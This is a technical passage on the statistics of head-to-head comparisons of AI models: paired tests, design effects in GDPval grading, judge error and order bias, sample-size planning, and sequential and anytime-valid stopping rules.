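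A win/loss record discards the size of each difference. If the differences follow a bell curve, the sign test needs about 1.6 times as many tasks as the t-test for the same power in large samples. The sign test can be more powerful when a few extreme scores dominate. In the software comparison by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 Max's 64–4–32 win–tie–loss record against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a sign-test p-value below 0.002, although their average scores differ by only 1 point.

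If a judge gives only win, tie or loss verdicts, scored as +1, 0 and −1, the Wilcoxon and permutation tests offer no advantage over the sign test because their exact p-values are the same.

With graded scores and few tasks, a permutation test is safer than a bootstrap. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of AI theorem proving, uses exact randomization p-values for one set of comparisons because bootstrap p-values over 11 problems come out too small. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) simulated one comparison with no true difference, and the bootstrap wrongly found a difference in 12% of 600 runs. A permutation test, which swapped the two conditions' results within each item, did so in 7% of 180 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of 5%. Kotawala recommends a paired bootstrap for graded scores and found its false positive rate within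 one percentage point of 5%, but in simulations with 500 items.

### Two models tested against the same baseline

Suppose models A and B each faced the same human expert on the same 40 tasks. A beat the expert on 24 (60%) and B on 18 (45%), with no ties. The Wilson intervals are 45% to 74% for A and 31% to 60% for B. Their overlap is little help in judging whether A does better, because each interval allows for the chance of drawing easy or hard tasks, and both models faced the same tasks.

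For each task, the evaluator subtracts B's half-credit score against the expert from A's. If A beat the expert and B tied, the difference is +½. The average difference is the gap between the two half-credit rates, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √40. A permutation test that flips the signs of the differences gives the p-value. Without ties, every difference is +1, 0 or −1, and the test is McNemar's.

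The totals of 24 and 18 fit very different sets of tasks:

| | Mostly the same tasks | Mostly different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both beat the expert | 18 | 10 |
| Only A did | 6 | 14 |
| Only B did | 0 | 8 |
| Neither did | 16 | 8 |
| Gap | 15 points | 15 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 5.6 points | 11.5 points |
| Exact p | 0.031 | 0.29 |

In the most extreme case these totals allow, only A beats the expert on 22 tasks and only B does on 16, which gives a p-value of about 0.42. A reader who has only the two win rates cannot tell which case applies. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* likewise warns against inferring the result of a paired test from whether separate error bars overlap.

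Two models' p-values against the same baseline also don't show whether one model is better than the other. A model that beats the expert 27–13 has a p-value of 0.038, and one that wins 26–14 has a p-value of 0.081. A report could call the first "significantly better than the expert" and the second "not significantly better", though they are one task apart. Yang and Wang avoided this mistake by testing two new answer formats against each other as well as against an ordinary one, all on the same 20 beams. Opus 5 declined 3 with the ordinary format, 10 with the first new format and 14 with the second. The improvement from 3 to 10 had a p-value of 0.016, and the difference between 10 and 14 had a p-value of 0.22.

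## Repeated runs, several graders and judge error

The paired tests count each task once. Evaluators often collect several verdicts per task, by running each model more than once or by asking several graders, and may count every verdict as a separate observation. If five graders judge each of the 40 tasks and always agree, the record grows from 18–10–12 to 90–50–60, and the sign test's p-value falls from 0.36 to about 0.02, even though the four extra graders added no information about which model is better.

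### The 1,980 comparisons behind a GDPval score

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the published results cover a subset of 220. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each of seven models three times on every task in the subset. Three experts compared each output with the work of a human professional, which gives each model nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with the experts rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the human's or better. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the experts "in just over half the tasks", which is hard to reconcile with a best score below half. The two figures may be counted differently. If five of a task's nine comparisons favor the model, a majority count credits it with the whole task, while a count of comparisons credits it with five-ninths. Patwardhan and colleagues don't explain the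 phrase, so 47.6% is the safer figure to quote.

Scores have risen a lot since then. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmarks, lists a launch score of 84.9% from OpenAI in April 2026. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a rate that includes ties, so a GDPval percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which rate it is.

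Artificial Analysis reports Elo ratings for its own version of the test. In late November 2026, its top three were Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, each with a margin of about ±26 points. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the previous version of the test. A 45-point Elo deficit corresponds to an expected half-credit rate of about 44%.

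### The design effect

The nine GDPval comparisons on a task are not independent. They all use the same professional's deliverable, so if that person did poor work, the model will tend to win all nine. Each group of three also shares a model output.

Suppose each of m judgments on a task has variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is the m separate variances plus m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

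variance of the average = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the m judgments of a task were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/m. A correlation of ρ between them multiplies this variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the total number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For nine judgments per task and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, so 1,980 judgments have the precision of about 580 independent ones.

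| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective comparisons | 95% interval for 47.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,980 | 45.4% to 49.8% |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 582 | 43.5% to 51.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 396 | 42.7% to 52.5% |
| 1 | 9.0 | 220 | 41.0% to 54.2% |

Only the first row, which assumes independence, rules out a true rate of 50%.

The experts' agreement with each other gives a rough estimate of ρ. Two experts grading the same output agreed 71% of the time, counting a win from one and a tie from the other as half an agreement. If wins and losses are equally common and there are no ties, the agreement rate is (1 + ρ)/2, so 71% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.42. Judgments of two different outputs probably have a lower correlation, and agreement was also lower for the stronger models. For Claude Opus 4.1, a ρ of 0.3 therefore seems more likely than 0.5.

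Miller measured the effect of grouping on question-and-answer tests. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Its standard error was 1.62 points allowing for the grouping and 0.86 ignoring it, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a within-group correlation of about 0.28. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and allowing for the grouping tripled its standard error. On a third test, with about three questions per passage, allowing for the grouping raised the standard error by only 10%.

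However many judgments an evaluator collects on each task, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of tasks divided by ρ, which for 220 tasks is about 730 at ρ = 0.3 and 440 at ρ = 0.5. If OpenAI had had one expert grade one output on each of its 1,320 tasks, it would have needed a third fewer gradings than the 1,980 and obtained a more precise overall score.

### How to analyse several verdicts per task

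The simplest method is to average the verdicts within each task. An evaluator scores a win for A as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, so a task with two wins and a tie averages 0.67. The evaluator then uses the 40 averages in the usual standard error formula or in a permutation test that flips their signs.

To compute a cluster-robust standard error, the analyst subtracts the overall average from each individual verdict and adds up the results within each task. The analyst then squares the task totals, sums the squares, takes the square root of that sum and divides it by the number of verdicts. Miller gives a version for the difference between two models. This method and simple averaging give almost the same answer when every task has the same number of verdicts, so it is mainly useful when some tasks have more verdicts than others.

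The third method is a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks and keeps all the verdicts on each one. The job-search company Indeed tested several versions of this bootstrap on 2,000 simulated datasets. Each dataset had 200 inputs and a model that gave the right label 70% of the time.

| What the bootstrap resamples | Runs per input | Coverage of 95% interval | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
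| Inputs | 1 | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Inputs, with all their runs | 5 | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Inputs, then runs within each input | 5 | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Inputs, then one run from each | 5 | 100% | 12.7 |
| Inputs, using the most common answer | 5 | 0% | 8.9 |

Resampling the runs as well as the inputs counts the run-to-run noise roughly twice. Scoring the most common answer across runs gives the correct accuracy for a product that takes a vote, but not for one that answers once. If a model is right 70% of the time and there are only two possible answers, the majority of three independent runs is right 78% of the time. Majority verdicts from graders inflate a win rate in the same way. If each of three graders independently prefers A on 60% of tasks, the majority prefers A on 65%.

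Indeed's simulations used at least 100 inputs, and the company cites earlier work in which the same bootstrap understated the variance with far fewer groups. With 40 tasks, a permutation test on the task averages is safer.

None of this matters when each task has only one verdict. Lee compared ordinary and cluster-robust standard errors for well-sampled pairs of models on Chatbot Arena and found a median ratio of 1.000. Visitors write their own prompts there, and more than 99.9% of the prompts had a single vote for a given pair of models. The result doesn't apply to GDPval, or to MT-Bench, a fixed question set on which several people judge each answer. Lee grouped the votes only by prompt, so the check would not detect correlation between votes by the same visitor.

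Correlation across all judgments is much more damaging than correlation within tasks. Lee calculates that detecting an edge of 5 points takes 1,051 independent judgments, or 1,174 if every pair of judgments has a correlation of 0.0001. If the correlation is 0.001, no number of judgments is enough, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/0.001, or 1,000.

### Variation from tasks, runs and judges

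The noise in a record with repeated runs and several graders comes from three sources. A different set of tasks might have suited A better or worse, A might have written a better or worse answer on another attempt, and another grader might have given a different verdict. With N tasks, K outputs per task and G graders per output, the variance of the average score is:

variance = [σ²(task) + σ²(run)/K + σ²(judge)/(K × G)] / N

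Extra runs reduce the second and third terms, and extra graders reduce only the third. New tasks reduce all three.

Suppose tasks account for 30% of the variance of a single verdict, runs for 20% and judges for 50%. The table compares several designs under these assumptions, each with 220 tasks.

| Outputs per task | Graders per output | Effective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 220 |
| 1 | 9 | 396 |
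| 3 | 3 | 521 |
| 9 | 1 | 582 |
| unlimited | 1 | 733 |

Nine graders are most useful when each sees a different output. A grader's hour usually costs much more than another model run, so an evaluator with a fixed grading budget should generate a new output for each grader.

An interval for what the National Institute of Standards and Technology calls benchmark accuracy leaves out the task term because it treats the 220 tasks as fixed. With these shares, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.1 would be 45.3% to 49.9%. An interval for generalized accuracy includes the task term and runs from 43.3% to 51.9%.

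Some published intervals account for even less of the uncertainty. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for their agreement rates by resampling the grades on each output. They kept the tasks and outputs fixed, so the intervals reflect only the noise in the grades.

Extra runs help less when more of the variance comes from the tasks. Miller gives the example of a pass/fail test where the model's chance of passing each question is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

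In tests by Indeed, the share of variation that came from repeated runs differed widely between models. The tests measured whether small models answered multiple-choice questions better when the prompt told them to think step by step, with five runs per question. On mathematics questions, Gemma 3 12B gained 42 points from the instruction. The gain varied by question but hardly at all by run, so five runs made the interval only 3% narrower than one run did. Qwen 3 8B's scores with and without the instruction differed by just 1 point. Most of the variation was between runs, and five runs made the interval 54% narrower. Indeed suggests starting with three to five runs, which is enough to estimate how much variation comes from questions and how much from runs, and then deciding whether more are worthwhile.

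Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and some evaluators set it to zero to try to remove run-to-run variation. Miller advises against this unless people will use the model at that setting. In his true/false example, a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. The variance from a single run is the same as before, but all of it now comes from the questions, so extra runs can't reduce it.

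### Giving both models the same luck

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) propose using the same random numbers for both models being compared. Their starting example is two identical copies of one model. If the copies use separate random numbers, they will answer some questions differently, and an evaluator may need many answers to be confident that they are equally good. With shared random numbers, the copies write identical answers.

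The method also helps when the models are similar but not identical. Suppose every task has one good and one bad one-word answer, and A gives the good answer 60% of the time while B does so 50% of the time.

| | Wins for A | Ties | Losses for A | Net margin | Variance per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random numbers | 30% | 50% | 20% | 10 points | 0.49 |
| Shared random numbers | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10 points | 0.09 |

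With shared numbers, A gives the good answer whenever B does, so A never loses. The margin stays the same and the variance falls by a factor of more than five, so the evaluator needs less than a fifth as many tasks for the same precision.

In experiments with small open models, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions on benchmark questions when the models shared random numbers. The saving was largest for closely related models and almost zero for very different ones. They also had GPT-4o judge six Llama models' answers to 500 arena questions. Some of the six were compressed versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model. One compressed version tied 11% to 24% more often with its three closest relatives when they shared random numbers. It was level with the original for first place when the models used separate numbers, but the original ranked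 first alone when they shared them.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that sharing random numbers can change a ranking even with unlimited data. In their example, three models answer two prompts, and ranking them by average raw win rate puts the first model last with separate numbers and first with shared numbers. Ranking the same models by net margin puts the first model on top either way, because the net margin between any two of them is the same under both methods.

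The method requires access to both models' token probabilities, and the models must divide text into the same tokens. It therefore suits a laboratory comparing two versions of its own model much better than a customer comparing rival companies' products.

Any evaluator can test the judging process by comparing a model with itself, generating two sets of answers from model A and having the judge compare them as usual. The true margin is zero, so a lopsided result suggests a fault, perhaps that the judge always saw the same set first. A check on 40 tasks catches only large faults, because an 18–12 split on 30 decisive (untied) tasks could easily happen by chance. The tie rate also gives a baseline. If the judge prefers one of A's answers to the other on 28 of 40 tasks, then 30 decisive tasks against B are no evidence that the two models differ.

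### How judge error shrinks an edge

So far the judge's verdict has been the definition of a win. Suppose instead that one output really is better on each decisive task, and that the judge picks it with probability a. If A's output is better with probability p, the judge prefers A with probability pa + (1 − p)(1 − a). Writing p as ½ + δ turns this into:

observed win rate = ½ + (2a − 1)δ

A judge who is right 80% of the time shrinks every measured edge to 60% of its true size. The number of tasks needed to detect an edge is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting it with this judge takes about 2.8 times (1/0.6²) as many tasks as with a perfect one.

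| Judge accuracy | Share of the edge that remains | A true 60% appears as | Tasks needed, compared with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 58% | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 60% | 56% | 2.8 times |
| 70% | 40% | 54% | 6.3 times |
| 60% | 20% | 52% | 25 times |

Random errors of this kind hide real differences but don't create false ones, because a judge that makes them still prefers each of two equal models half the time.

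GDPval's agreement rates give a rough estimate of a. If two experts make independent errors, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so 71% agreement implies that each is right about 82% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-based automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 74%. By this estimate, a comparison graded by experts needs about 2.4 times as many tasks as one graded by a perfect judge, and a comparison graded by the automated grader needs about 4.2 times as many.

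This calculation ignores ties and treats every disagreement as a mistake, though some disagreements are surely matters of taste. Patwardhan and colleagues also had other experts re-rate the tasks GPT-5 had lost, and in about 23% of those ratings the expert preferred GPT-5's version.

The calculation also fails if judges make the same mistakes. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, had 12 open models compare pairs of replies to hateful messages. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two most similar judges reached 0.76 with each other on which reply was more coherent, but no more than 0.21 with human experts. If three judges have a correlation of 0.76 with one another, the design effect is 2.52, and the panel provides about as much information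 as 1.2 independent judges. Agreement within a panel of language models is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right.

The judges in that study were older open models, and about half of the expert labels for coherence were ties, so the figures may understate what current judges can do. Alali and colleagues also found that some judges matched the experts better when they scored each reply separately; Qwen 2.5 72B's kappa, for example, rose from 0.25 to 0.35. Landesberg, however, found that judges did better when they saw both answers. Alali and colleagues derived their expert labels from separate scores on a short scale, which may have favoured judges that also scored replies separately.

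### Order bias and other favouritism

A biased judge can create a false lead. Suppose the judge picks whichever output comes first on a fifth of the decisive tasks and judges the rest correctly, and that A's true decisive win rate is 60%. If A always comes first, its measured win rate is 0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68%. If A always comes second, its measured win rate is 48%, and B appears better.

An evaluator can avoid this by showing each model first on a random half of the tasks, which gives an average of 58%. The bias then shrinks the edge slightly, as random error does, but no longer favours either model. Judging every pair in both orders is more thorough. If the judge prefers the same output both times, the model that produced it wins the task, and if the verdicts conflict, the evaluator records a tie. The number of conflicts also indicates how unreliable the judge is. The two verdicts on a task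 still count as one observation, so 40 tasks judged in both orders are a sample of 40.

Swapping the order of the outputs does not correct for a judge who favours one model's style. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names, but they warn that experts may still have recognised some outputs. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

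### Correcting a judge with a small human-labelled sample

Language models can judge hundreds of tasks cheaply, and experts can check a few dozen of them. Suppose a language model prefers A on 56% of 400 tasks. The language model and an expert both judge another 50 tasks, chosen at random from the same source. The expert prefers A on 30 of these and the language model on 28, and they disagree on 10.

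One way to correct for judge error is to reverse the shrinkage formula. The judge matched the expert on 40 of the 50 tasks, so its estimated accuracy is 80%. The observed win rate of 56% is 6 points above 50%, and dividing that edge by 0.6 gives 10 points, or a corrected win rate of 60%. But the 95% Wilson interval for the judge's accuracy runs from 67% to 89%, which would put the corrected win rate between 58% and 68%, even before allowing for noise in the observed 56%. The method also assumes that the judge's errors favour neither model.

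Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, doesn't need that assumption. The evaluator takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average difference between expert and judge on the small one:

corrected win rate = 56% + (60% − 56%) = 60%

The variance is the sum of the variances of the two averages. The 400 judge verdicts contribute a standard error of 2.5 points and the 50 differences contribute 6.3, which combine to 6.8. The 50 expert verdicts alone give 60% with a standard error of 6.9 points, so the 400 judge verdicts add almost no precision. A refinement that gives the judge's verdicts less weight reduces the standard error to about 5.7 points. If the judge and the expert had disagreed on only 2 of the 50 tasks, and the expert had given both to A, the basic method's standard error would have been 3.7 points.

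The correction therefore removes the judge's bias on average, but it makes the result much more precise only if the judge is already accurate. Evaluators should also collect a new labelled sample for each pair of models, because a correction estimated on one pair could be wrong for the next. OpenAI's automated grader, for example, agreed with the experts less often on outputs from capable OpenAI models than on outputs from other companies' models.

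## How many tasks are needed, and when two models may be called equal

Model A's 18–10–12 record covers too few tasks to show which model is better, even with one careful verdict on every task. The number of tasks needed depends mainly on how far apart the models are, and an evaluator can calculate it before collecting any verdicts.

### The number of decisive tasks

If two models are equally good, the observed win rate over n decisive tasks has a standard error of 1/(2√n). A win for A is significant at the 5% level if the rate is at least 1.96 standard errors above 50%. If A has a true edge of δ, the observed rate centres on 50% + δ instead, with almost the same standard error. It will clear the threshold 80% of the time if the threshold is 0.84 standard errors below that centre. The edge therefore has to span 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, and solving for n gives:

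n = (1.96 + 0.84)²/(4δ²)

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84. If a share t of tasks end in ties, the evaluator divides n by 1 − t to get the total number of tasks. The table gives n and the total, using A and B's tie rate of 25%.

| True decisive win rate | Decisive tasks, 80% power | Decisive tasks, 90% power | All tasks, 80% power | All tasks, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 | 1,047 | 1,401 |
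| 60% | 196 | 263 | 262 | 350 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 | 116 | 156 |
| 70% | 49 | 66 | 65 | 88 |
| 75% | 31 | 42 | 42 | 56 |

Halving the edge takes four times as many tasks. The exact sign test needs slightly more than these figures because it is conservative. The figures refer to the edge in the judge's verdicts, which is smaller than the true edge when the judge makes errors. With a judge who is right 80% of the time, detecting a true 60% win rate with 80% power takes about 545 decisive tasks instead of 196.

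Some published evaluations do this calculation in advance. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests whether language models favour their own answers when they act as judges, calculates that detecting a 65% win rate with 90% power requires about 114 observations, close to the 117 above.

An evaluator who cares about the net margin D can use the same formula in another form, because D = 2δ(1 − t):

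total tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − t)/D²

With a 25% tie rate, detecting a net margin of 10 points takes about 589 tasks. A higher tie rate reduces this number, because the same net margin means a larger edge among the tasks that aren't tied.

### What 30 decisive tasks can detect

With 30 decisive tasks and 80% power, the formula gives a minimum detectable edge of about 25 points, which means a true win rate of about 75%. A must win at least 21 of the 30 tasks for the result to be significant. If its true win rate is 60%, it does so only 18% of the time.

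The 18% of comparisons that reach significance also exaggerate the difference, because a win rate must be at least 70% to be significant. The table gives exact figures for 30 decisive tasks.

| True decisive win rate | Chance of a significant win | Average win rate when significant | Apparent edge divided by true edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7% | 72% | 4.5 |
| 60% | 18% | 73% | 2.3 |
| 65% | 36% | 74% | 1.6 |
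| 70% | 59% | 76% | 1.3 |
| 75% | 80% | 78% | 1.1 |

In small comparisons, the average win rate observed among significant wins is much the same whether the true rate is 55% or 70%. A reader who sees only the significant results would therefore think that most winning models are far ahead. At a true rate of 55%, about one in 15 significant results favours the worse model.

An exaggerated win rate can also make follow-up studies too small. An evaluator who trusts a 73% result would plan a repeat with about 37 decisive tasks. If the true rate is 60%, that repeat has only a little over a 20% chance of reaching significance, and it would probably fail and seem to contradict the first result.

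### How close real models are

Lee applied the sample-size formula to human votes on the 34 well-sampled Chatbot Arena pairs from the earlier tie analysis and on 15 MT-Bench pairs. The calculation dropped ties and used 90% power. Separating the typical pair took only 26 judgments on Chatbot Arena and 32 on MT-Bench, but separating close pairs was much harder.

| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
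| Pairs with an edge of 10 points or less | 6 of 34 (18%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Median edge of those pairs | 7.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Judgments needed at that edge | 506 | 1,878 |

These requirements are rough because they come from only six pairs and three pairs. Lee's interval for the 10th-percentile edge among the Chatbot Arena pairs runs from 5.7 to 18.6 points, so the number of judgments needed could be as high as about 810 or as low as 76.

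Lee also reports that 41% of 66 model pairs on a coding arena had edges of 10 points or less, but some of those pairs had only 10 decisive votes. A model with a true win rate of 70% wins between 4 and 6 of 10 votes about a third of the time, so that group probably includes pairs that are not close.

Comparisons between leading models tend to be close. In the 100-task software test by Vrdoljak and colleagues, the top model won 56% of its decisive tasks against the runner-up. If that were the true rate, a test with the same 6% tie rate would need about 580 tasks to detect the difference with 80% power.

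### Why spreading judgments differently seldom helps

When judgments are limited, an evaluator may learn more by concentrating them on the kinds of prompt where one model's edge is largest, because each decisive judgment provides information roughly in proportion to the square of that edge. If A has the same 10-point edge on every kind, concentrating judgments gains nothing. Lee proves that, in the worst case, an evaluator who doesn't know where the models differ can't do substantially better than spreading judgments in proportion to how common each kind of prompt is, because any neglected kind could be where the difference lies.

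Testing on one kind of prompt can reduce the number of judgments needed if the difference between the models is concentrated there. Suppose A has a 20-point edge on coding prompts, which make up half the set, and none on the rest. The average edge is 10 points, so a test on all prompts needs 196 decisive judgments, while a test on coding alone needs 49. But the evaluator first has to find out that the models differ on coding. Lee tested a two-stage method that uses some of the judgments on a small sample of every kind of prompt, then the rest on the kinds that showed the largest differences. The significance test uses only the second stage, because those kinds were chosen for their apparent differences in the first.

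Replaying this on existing votes gave no average benefit on Chatbot Arena and sometimes reduced power. On MT-Bench, average power across the 15 pairs rose from 6.7% to 8.1%, but most pairs gained nothing. Even a successful search supports only a narrower conclusion. In the example above, it would show that A is better at coding, not that A is better on the whole set.

Lee suggests that using a curated set of prompts could also reduce the number of judgments needed. Among model pairs that appeared in both MT-Bench, which is curated, and Chatbot Arena, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena. The evidence that curation produces larger edges is mixed, since the median edge in Lee's data is 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Chatbot Arena. Results from a curated set also apply to a narrower range of prompts.

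### Planning from a pilot

Lee advises evaluators to collect a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments, estimate the edge, and put it into the formula. If the estimated edge is about 5 points or less, they should expect to need around 1,000 judgments. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 judgments gives a win rate of 56%, which is an edge of 6 points and implies about 731 judgments.

The trouble is that 28 wins out of 50 has a 95% Wilson interval of 42% to 69%. At the upper end, about 75 judgments would be enough. The interval also includes 50%, at which no number would be. One changed verdict moves the plan a long way:

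| Pilot result | Estimated edge | Judgments the formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 50 | 4 points | about 1,640 |
| 28 of 50 | 6 points | about 730 |
| 29 of 50 | 8 points | about 410 |
| 30 of 50 | 10 points | about 263 |

Lee has some evidence that pilots work. Among pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, the edge after the first 50 votes had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the final edge. But the models in most of those pairs were far apart in strength, and a pilot can easily distinguish an 80% win rate from a 55% one. A pilot of 50 implies that 50 judgments are enough only if it shows a win rate of at least 73%, in which case the pilot result is already statistically significant. For close models, which are the ones that need planning, a pilot shows little more than that they may be close.

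It is better to plan for the smallest difference that matters to the evaluator. If a company would switch models only for a decisive win rate of 60% or more, it needs 196 decisive tasks for 80% power. The study would probably miss a true rate of 53%, but a difference that small would not change the company's choice. A pilot is still useful for finding unclear instructions and estimating the tie rate. A's 10 ties in 40 tasks give an interval of 14% to 40% for the tie rate, so reaching 196 decisive tasks would take about 230 to 330 tasks in total, a much narrower range than the pilot gives for the edge.

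### Adding tasks until the result is significant

Adding tasks after a non-significant result and testing again raises the chance of declaring a false winner. Suppose an evaluator compares two equal models with an exact sign test after 30, 40 and 50 decisive tasks and stops at the first significant result. The chance of a false winner is 4.3% at the first test, 6.0% by the second and 7.1% by the third. These figures start below 5% because the exact test is conservative. If each test had a false positive rate of exactly 5%, the overall rate would reach 14% after five equally spaced tests and 19% after ten.

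The false-positive rate rises because a lucky run ends the study and becomes the published result, while an unlucky run leads to more tasks and another chance. With unlimited tasks, this rule will eventually produce a significant result for two equal models. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) give the same warning about stopping a fixed-size test at the first rejection in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*.

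Stopping early does no harm if the results did not influence the decision, for instance because funding ended on a date fixed beforehand. In practice, it is hard to tell whether the results played a part. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) points out that evaluators who pay for every query routinely stop early because of budgets, withdrawn models or interim results.

### A sequential test that allows early stopping

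Chess programmers face this problem all the time, because a typical change to a strong program improves it by very little and each game takes little computing time. They use the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which checks the evidence as results come in and stops when there is enough. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, virtually all top chess programs, including Stockfish, use it.

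The test compares two hypotheses that the developer chooses in advance, for example that a change adds nothing and that it adds 5 Elo points. After every result, it calculates the logarithm of how many times more probable the results so far are under the second hypothesis than under the first. It accepts the second hypothesis if this value reaches an upper boundary, accepts the first if it reaches a lower boundary, and otherwise continues. With a 5% limit on each kind of error, the upper boundary is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and the lower is −2.94.

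Draws add a complication, because the probability of the results also depends on the draw rate, which nobody knows. Michel, in *The SPRT without draw model, elo model or whatever*, proposes using the draw rate that best fits the results under each hypothesis. The same method works for models A and B. Suppose that the evaluator decides in advance to compare a half-credit win rate of 50% with one of 57.5%, which is a decisive win rate of 60% when a quarter of tasks are ties. For A's record, the best-fitting rates are:

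| | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal models (50%) | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| A better (57.5%) | 45% | 25% | 30% |

The logarithm of the ratio is then:

18 × log(0.45/0.375) + 10 × log(0.25/0.25) + 12 × log(0.30/0.375) = 3.28 + 0 − 2.68 = 0.60

This is far from both boundaries, so the evaluator should continue. If the proportions of verdicts stayed the same, the test would stop in A's favour after about 195 tasks. On average it needs about 175 tasks under either hypothesis, while a fixed-size test with the same error limits needs about 360.

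The test saves fewer tasks when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. *SPRT questions* explains that the test takes longest on average at the midpoint, and one Stockfish test discussed there was still undecided after 233,707 games. For A and B, the average at the midpoint is about 285 tasks. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper ways to evaluate language models, also notes that comparing close models may take almost the full benchmark.

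A sequential test whose hypotheses are set for tiny gains is also slow to confirm large ones. In *sprt and margin of error*, gladius describes a match between two versions of the chess program Komodo, one of which searched further ahead. The match continued until the stronger version had 149 wins, 94 draws and 30 losses, long after an ordinary test would have been conclusive.

The error limits hold only if the evaluator follows the stopping rule. In the discussion of Michel's method, a user reported a match of 637 wins, 1,271 draws and 559 losses in which the SPRT had not reached a boundary. The sign test gives this record a p-value of about 0.02, but Michel warned that stopping the SPRT there would invalidate its error rates. The user had also entered all the losses first, so the program crossed the lower boundary and reported that the change had failed. Because the order of results matters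 in a sequential test, an AI evaluator should shuffle the tasks before starting, so that a run of similar ones doesn't trigger an early stop.

Stockfish's tests show how small a difference the method can detect. A change in February 2026 passed its first test after 89,472 games, with 23,291 wins, 43,286 draws and 22,895 losses, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026). It won 50.4% of the decisive games. The change then had to pass a second test with longer games. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that its tests treat games in pairs, with five possible outcomes per pair, which saves many games over counting each game separately. Two verdicts on the same task, one in each order, form the same kind of pair.

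### Intervals that remain valid at every look

The SPRT requires two hypotheses and a strict stopping rule. An anytime-valid test keeps its false positive rate at or below 5% whenever the evaluator stops. Zhou and colleagues explain such tests as bets, in which the evaluator starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each verdict at odds that would be fair if the models were equal. If they are equal, the evaluator can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so reaching 20 is significant at the 5% level.

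In a simple betting strategy, the evaluator estimates the probability that A will win the next decisive task as (wins so far + 1)/(tasks so far + 2). The evaluator's money is multiplied by twice that probability if A wins, and by twice the probability of a loss if A loses. After 18 wins and 12 losses, in any order, the evaluator has 0.40 units, down from 1 at the start. A would need at least 24 wins for the evaluator to finish the 30 tasks with 20 units, compared with 21 wins for the ordinary test. An early run of wins can reach 20 units much sooner. For example, eight straight wins from the start give about 28.

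Repeating the calculation with other fair odds gives an interval containing every win rate that the bets have not yet ruled out. For A it runs from 33% to 83%, while the Wilson interval runs from 42% to 75%. The first interval is wider because it allows for checking the results as often as one likes.

Other methods reduce that penalty when the evaluator has a maximum number of tasks in mind. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) shows how to build an anytime-valid test that gives the same answer as an ordinary test at the planned size. The method in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) calculates at each step how likely the ordinary test is to be significant if the remaining results are pure chance, and stops when that probability is high enough. Suppose the plan is 40 decisive tasks, and A must win 27 for a significant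 result. If A has won 24 of the first 30, it would get the other three wins by chance 95% of the time, so the last ten tasks are unlikely to change the result.

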